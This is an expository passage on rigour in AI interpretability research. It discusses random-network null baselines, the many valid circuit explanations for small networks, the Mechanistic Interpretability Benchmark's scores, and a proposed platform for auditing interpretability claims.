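*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers catch flawed tests by treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would report its uncertainty and test it against a null baseline.

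Their first demonstration resembles the brain scan in the title. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly weighted version of BERT, an older language model, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each sentence was positive. Some correlations looked significant without a correction for multiple tests.

A correction would remove those results. It would not remove an effect that is too large to be luck but also appears in random networks. For that, the team proposes running the same method on B random networks and calculating

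p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine match it, p is 10/101, or about 0.10, which is weak evidence that the method has found anything the model learned. With only 20 random networks, p is 1/21, just below 0.05, if none matches.

The team tried this on three uses of probes. When they trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

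The third test revisited the claim that language models learn something like a map of the world, which is based on the finding that a linear probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, a linear probe on the embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights, a probe still accounted for about 38%. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

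These results don't show that BERT ignores sentiment or grammar. Layers with random weights scramble information about the words but don't erase it, so a probe can still learn that "terrible" usually means a bad review. Researchers need to compare the probe's accuracy on the trained model with its accuracy on the random ones, because a comparison with guessing doesn't show how much training added.

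The choice of baseline also matters. Randomising every weight shows whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the map test, shows whether the later layers added anything. Many of these baselines take little compute, because they need no retraining and sometimes require only one extra run of the model.

The team would exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. Casper also wanted exploration to continue, as long as researchers were honest that their work was exploratory.

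### Several explanations for one behaviour

An explanation can beat every random network even when other explanations fit just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives an input X of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. The circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all pass.

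To distinguish them, the researcher can set X to 0 and force one component to 1.

| | Output when A is forced to 1 | Output when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of "A alone" | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of "B alone" | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of "A and B" | 1 | 1 |
| Real network | 1 | 1 |

Only "A and B" predicts both results. Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, but here that preference would have ruled out the right answer. Real networks also have backup pathways, and it is much harder to know which interventions would reveal them.

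In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problem is in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then combine the answers.

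The team tried the field's two main strategies. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and they could interpret each one as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second strategy was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tested two algorithms by changing internal values and checking whether the algorithm and the network responded in the same way. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

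Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

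These totals probably make the problem look worse than it is. Two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count separately, as does the same algorithm in a different group of neurons. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few chances to rule out an explanation. The researchers acknowledge that large language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. That's reasonable, since nobody can do the same exhaustive search in a large model.

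Whether an explanation has to be unique may depend on what it is used for. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that works. But if a company says it has removed the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour, a second pathway that it overlooked could bring the behaviour back.

When the evidence can't single out one explanation, researchers can at least state their assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose requiring this of any paper that makes a causal claim, as econometrics does. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the researchers have found all the relevant components, that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the score measures the behaviour they care about. The subspace patching dispute was largely about the second assumption. Stating it would have shown readers which experiment to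 try next.

The rule is sensible, but the accompanying audit is weak evidence that the field needs it. Lin and Liu selected ten papers by hand and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions. One person coded these papers. Two coders then examined 30 papers, but they worked from titles and abstracts, so they couldn't tell whether the main text contained such a section. The audit also wrongly describes the model in *Towards Monosemanticity* as GPT-2, when it was a one-layer transformer.

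### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

If every team tests its method on its own tasks with its own score, readers can't tell which method is best. Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB*, to make the comparison fair, and ICML published it in 2025. It has four tasks: the indirect object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The team included the last two, which were new or nearly new to the field, because researchers who always study the same tasks may get better only at those tasks.

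Researchers develop their methods on public data, then submit the results for scoring on a private test set. For the indirect object task, the private set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

The first part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. It replaces everything outside a circuit with values from a different input and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains:

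f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer that would be correct for the other input, C is the circuit, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 3 for N, −1 for ∅ and 2 for C, then f is 3/4, so the circuit recovers 75% of the behaviour.

A researcher could still get a flattering result by choosing a convenient circuit size. The benchmark therefore makes each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combines the results into two scores:

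CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. CPR is higher for methods that find the components that help the model do the task. CMD measures how closely the circuits reproduce the whole model's behavior, including its mistakes, with 0 as a perfect score. The two scores can diverge because a circuit that leaves out components that hurt performance may do the task better than the whole model.

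Some of the CMD scores were:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, refined | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once, instead of patching connections one at a time. A refined version, which makes the estimate in several steps, did best overall. Information flow routes, which keeps connections that look important without intervening on them, did worse than random circuits in three of the 11 combinations of task and model. Without the random circuits for comparison, readers could not have told how bad a score of 0.83 was.

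The benchmark also includes a small model that the team trained to contain a known circuit. On this model, the refined method had an AUROC of 0.71 at identifying the circuit's connections (0.5 is chance), while the best method reached 0.81. This is only one artificial model, but it suggests that a method can be very good at finding circuits that reproduce a behaviour and less good at finding the circuit the model uses.

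The second part tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. For example, a model may solve 17 + 25 by carrying a one. A researcher says which part of the activations holds the carry, and the benchmark replaces that part with its value from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the researcher is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

Distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to guide its search for directions, did best overall. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than ordinary neurons. For example, when Gemma 2 answered the easier science questions, distributed alignment search located the variable for the answer's position with an average accuracy of 76% across layers, compared with 63% for neurons and 54% for latents. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it learned its directions for the task. But the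 comparison between latents and neurons was fair, because the team used the same training procedure to select from both.

Later that year, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable. Non-linear methods were much better at locating variables.

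The second result needs a null baseline. A sufficiently flexible non-linear method may be able to match an algorithm to a network that doesn't use it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this kind can generally produce explanations even for random networks. Leaderboards for such methods should therefore also show how each method performs on a random network.

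The benchmark addresses Casper's complaints about selected examples and inconsistent evaluation, but only partly addresses his complaint about toy tasks. It doesn't measure whether a method helps people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, control the model, or replace it with something simpler, which is what he most wanted to know.

### A platform for continuous review

Most papers in the field make claims about a particular circuit or feature. A benchmark of methods can't settle these claims, and evidence about them continues to appear after publication. In a paper ACL published in July 2026, Lan and colleagues propose a platform to collect that evidence and use it to develop common standards.

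People could post critiques, replications, failed experiments and unfinished work. Each experiment would have its own page, with its hypothesis, results and code, and someone else could continue it if the original researcher ran out of time. Readers could comment on a single graph instead of reviewing a whole paper. They could post anonymously, and anyone overwhelmed by comments could filter for those from verified experts.

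Guidelines would grow out of these discussions. A user might propose that every circuit paper should include a certain test, and link to experiments in which the test had exposed an error. Others could add cases where it gave a wrong result. The guideline would change with the evidence, and professional auditors could see the reasons for it. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, a standard called MIAME that sets the minimum researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

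The third part of the proposal is a tool that would link each claim to the particular graph, experiment or assumption it depends on, whereas citations usually point to a whole paper. Researchers who disagreed about these links could each keep their own version.

### Following one claim

Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which doctors use a model to recognise signs of a heart attack in short descriptions of patients. Researchers use activation patching and conclude that a few components do the reasoning. If this conclusion is right, developers could update only those components when medical guidelines change.

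The auditors define the behaviour exactly and collect the model, code, data and random seeds. They check the altered descriptions, in which the researchers replaced important symptoms with other realistic ones. The descriptions still read naturally and, as they should, make the model worse at labelling urgent cases. The auditors then repeat the main experiments with new seeds and similar descriptions, and get similar results. Researchers doing an ordinary replication might stop there and report success.

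But the auditors notice that the paper measures only the probability of the label "urgent". A patch could raise the probabilities of both "urgent" and "not urgent" from 30% to 40% by making other words less likely. The score would improve, but "urgent" would still be only as likely as "not urgent". When the auditors use the difference between the two labels' logits instead, several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect, or a negative one. They reject the paper's main claim and ask the researchers to repeat the study with a better measure, chosen in advance.

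The proposed platform would link the claim about the components to the patching experiment, and the experiment to its measure. Once the auditors posted their result, people following the claim would get a warning. The case could also support a guideline against using probability alone, and help others find papers with the same weakness.

Software might also estimate how likely a claim is to be true. In a simple version, a claim that needs three independent results, each 90% likely to be right, would have a score of 0.9³, or 73%. If new evidence reduced the probability of one result to 30%, the score would fall to 24%. But somebody has to supply the initial 90% estimates, and the final score may look more objective than it is. Lan and colleagues say that people should treat these scores only as suggestions.

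Real audits would rarely be this simple, because these auditors had complete access and a single change of measure settled the question. In the subspace patching dispute, specialists disagreed about whether the test was fair. A platform could not have resolved that disagreement, but it could have put both arguments on one page. A reader looking up the indirect object circuit on such a platform would also have found Variengien's lower figures beside the original one.

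### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that standards should wait because the field is young and its methods change quickly. Lan and colleagues reply that they want to begin a discussion, not impose finished rules, and that the field will be harder to organise once it is larger. They also expect general methods such as activation patching to last. The history of sparse autoencoders supports a modest version of their case. Detailed rules written in early 2024 might have made standard some scores that later proved poor, but a rule to test every method on a random network would have exposed the problem sooner.

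Others may fear that standards will discourage unusual research. Lan and colleagues want only minimum requirements, each with a stated reason, and would drop any that proved arbitrary. They answer people who think a method only needs to work in practice by pointing out that somebody still has to decide what counts as working and test the method in realistic conditions.

A more serious danger is that a study could follow every guideline and still be wrong, and the approval might make people trust it more than they should. Lan and colleagues say that passing an audit should be only one consideration among many, but they also hope that regulators and companies will use the guidelines to decide which findings to rely on in medicine and other risky settings. Those users often need a yes-or-no answer and are the least able to spot flaws that a checklist doesn't cover.

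The platform also needs users, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet gathered any. They aim to test the idea in future work, possibly through surveys and workshops. They hope that researchers will contribute in order to build a public record of their reviews and experiments, much as programmers use GitHub to show employers their code. But such a record will motivate few people until employers value it, and employers have little reason to value it while few people take part. ARBOR also started small, even though it offers contributors the chance of a publishable paper.

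An open platform would also attract machine-written contributions, as the field's main workshop already does. Lan and colleagues suggest using language models to check whether arguments are logical and to trace long chains of claims, with people checking the results. This could save time, but the few experts who already find many of the field's errors would still have to make the hardest judgements.

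The simpler standards could be adopted before a platform exists. The workshop's organisers could ask every author to report how many circuits or features they examined and how the method performed on a random network. Authors who want a place at the workshop would then have a reason to run these checks, whether or not they posted reviews.
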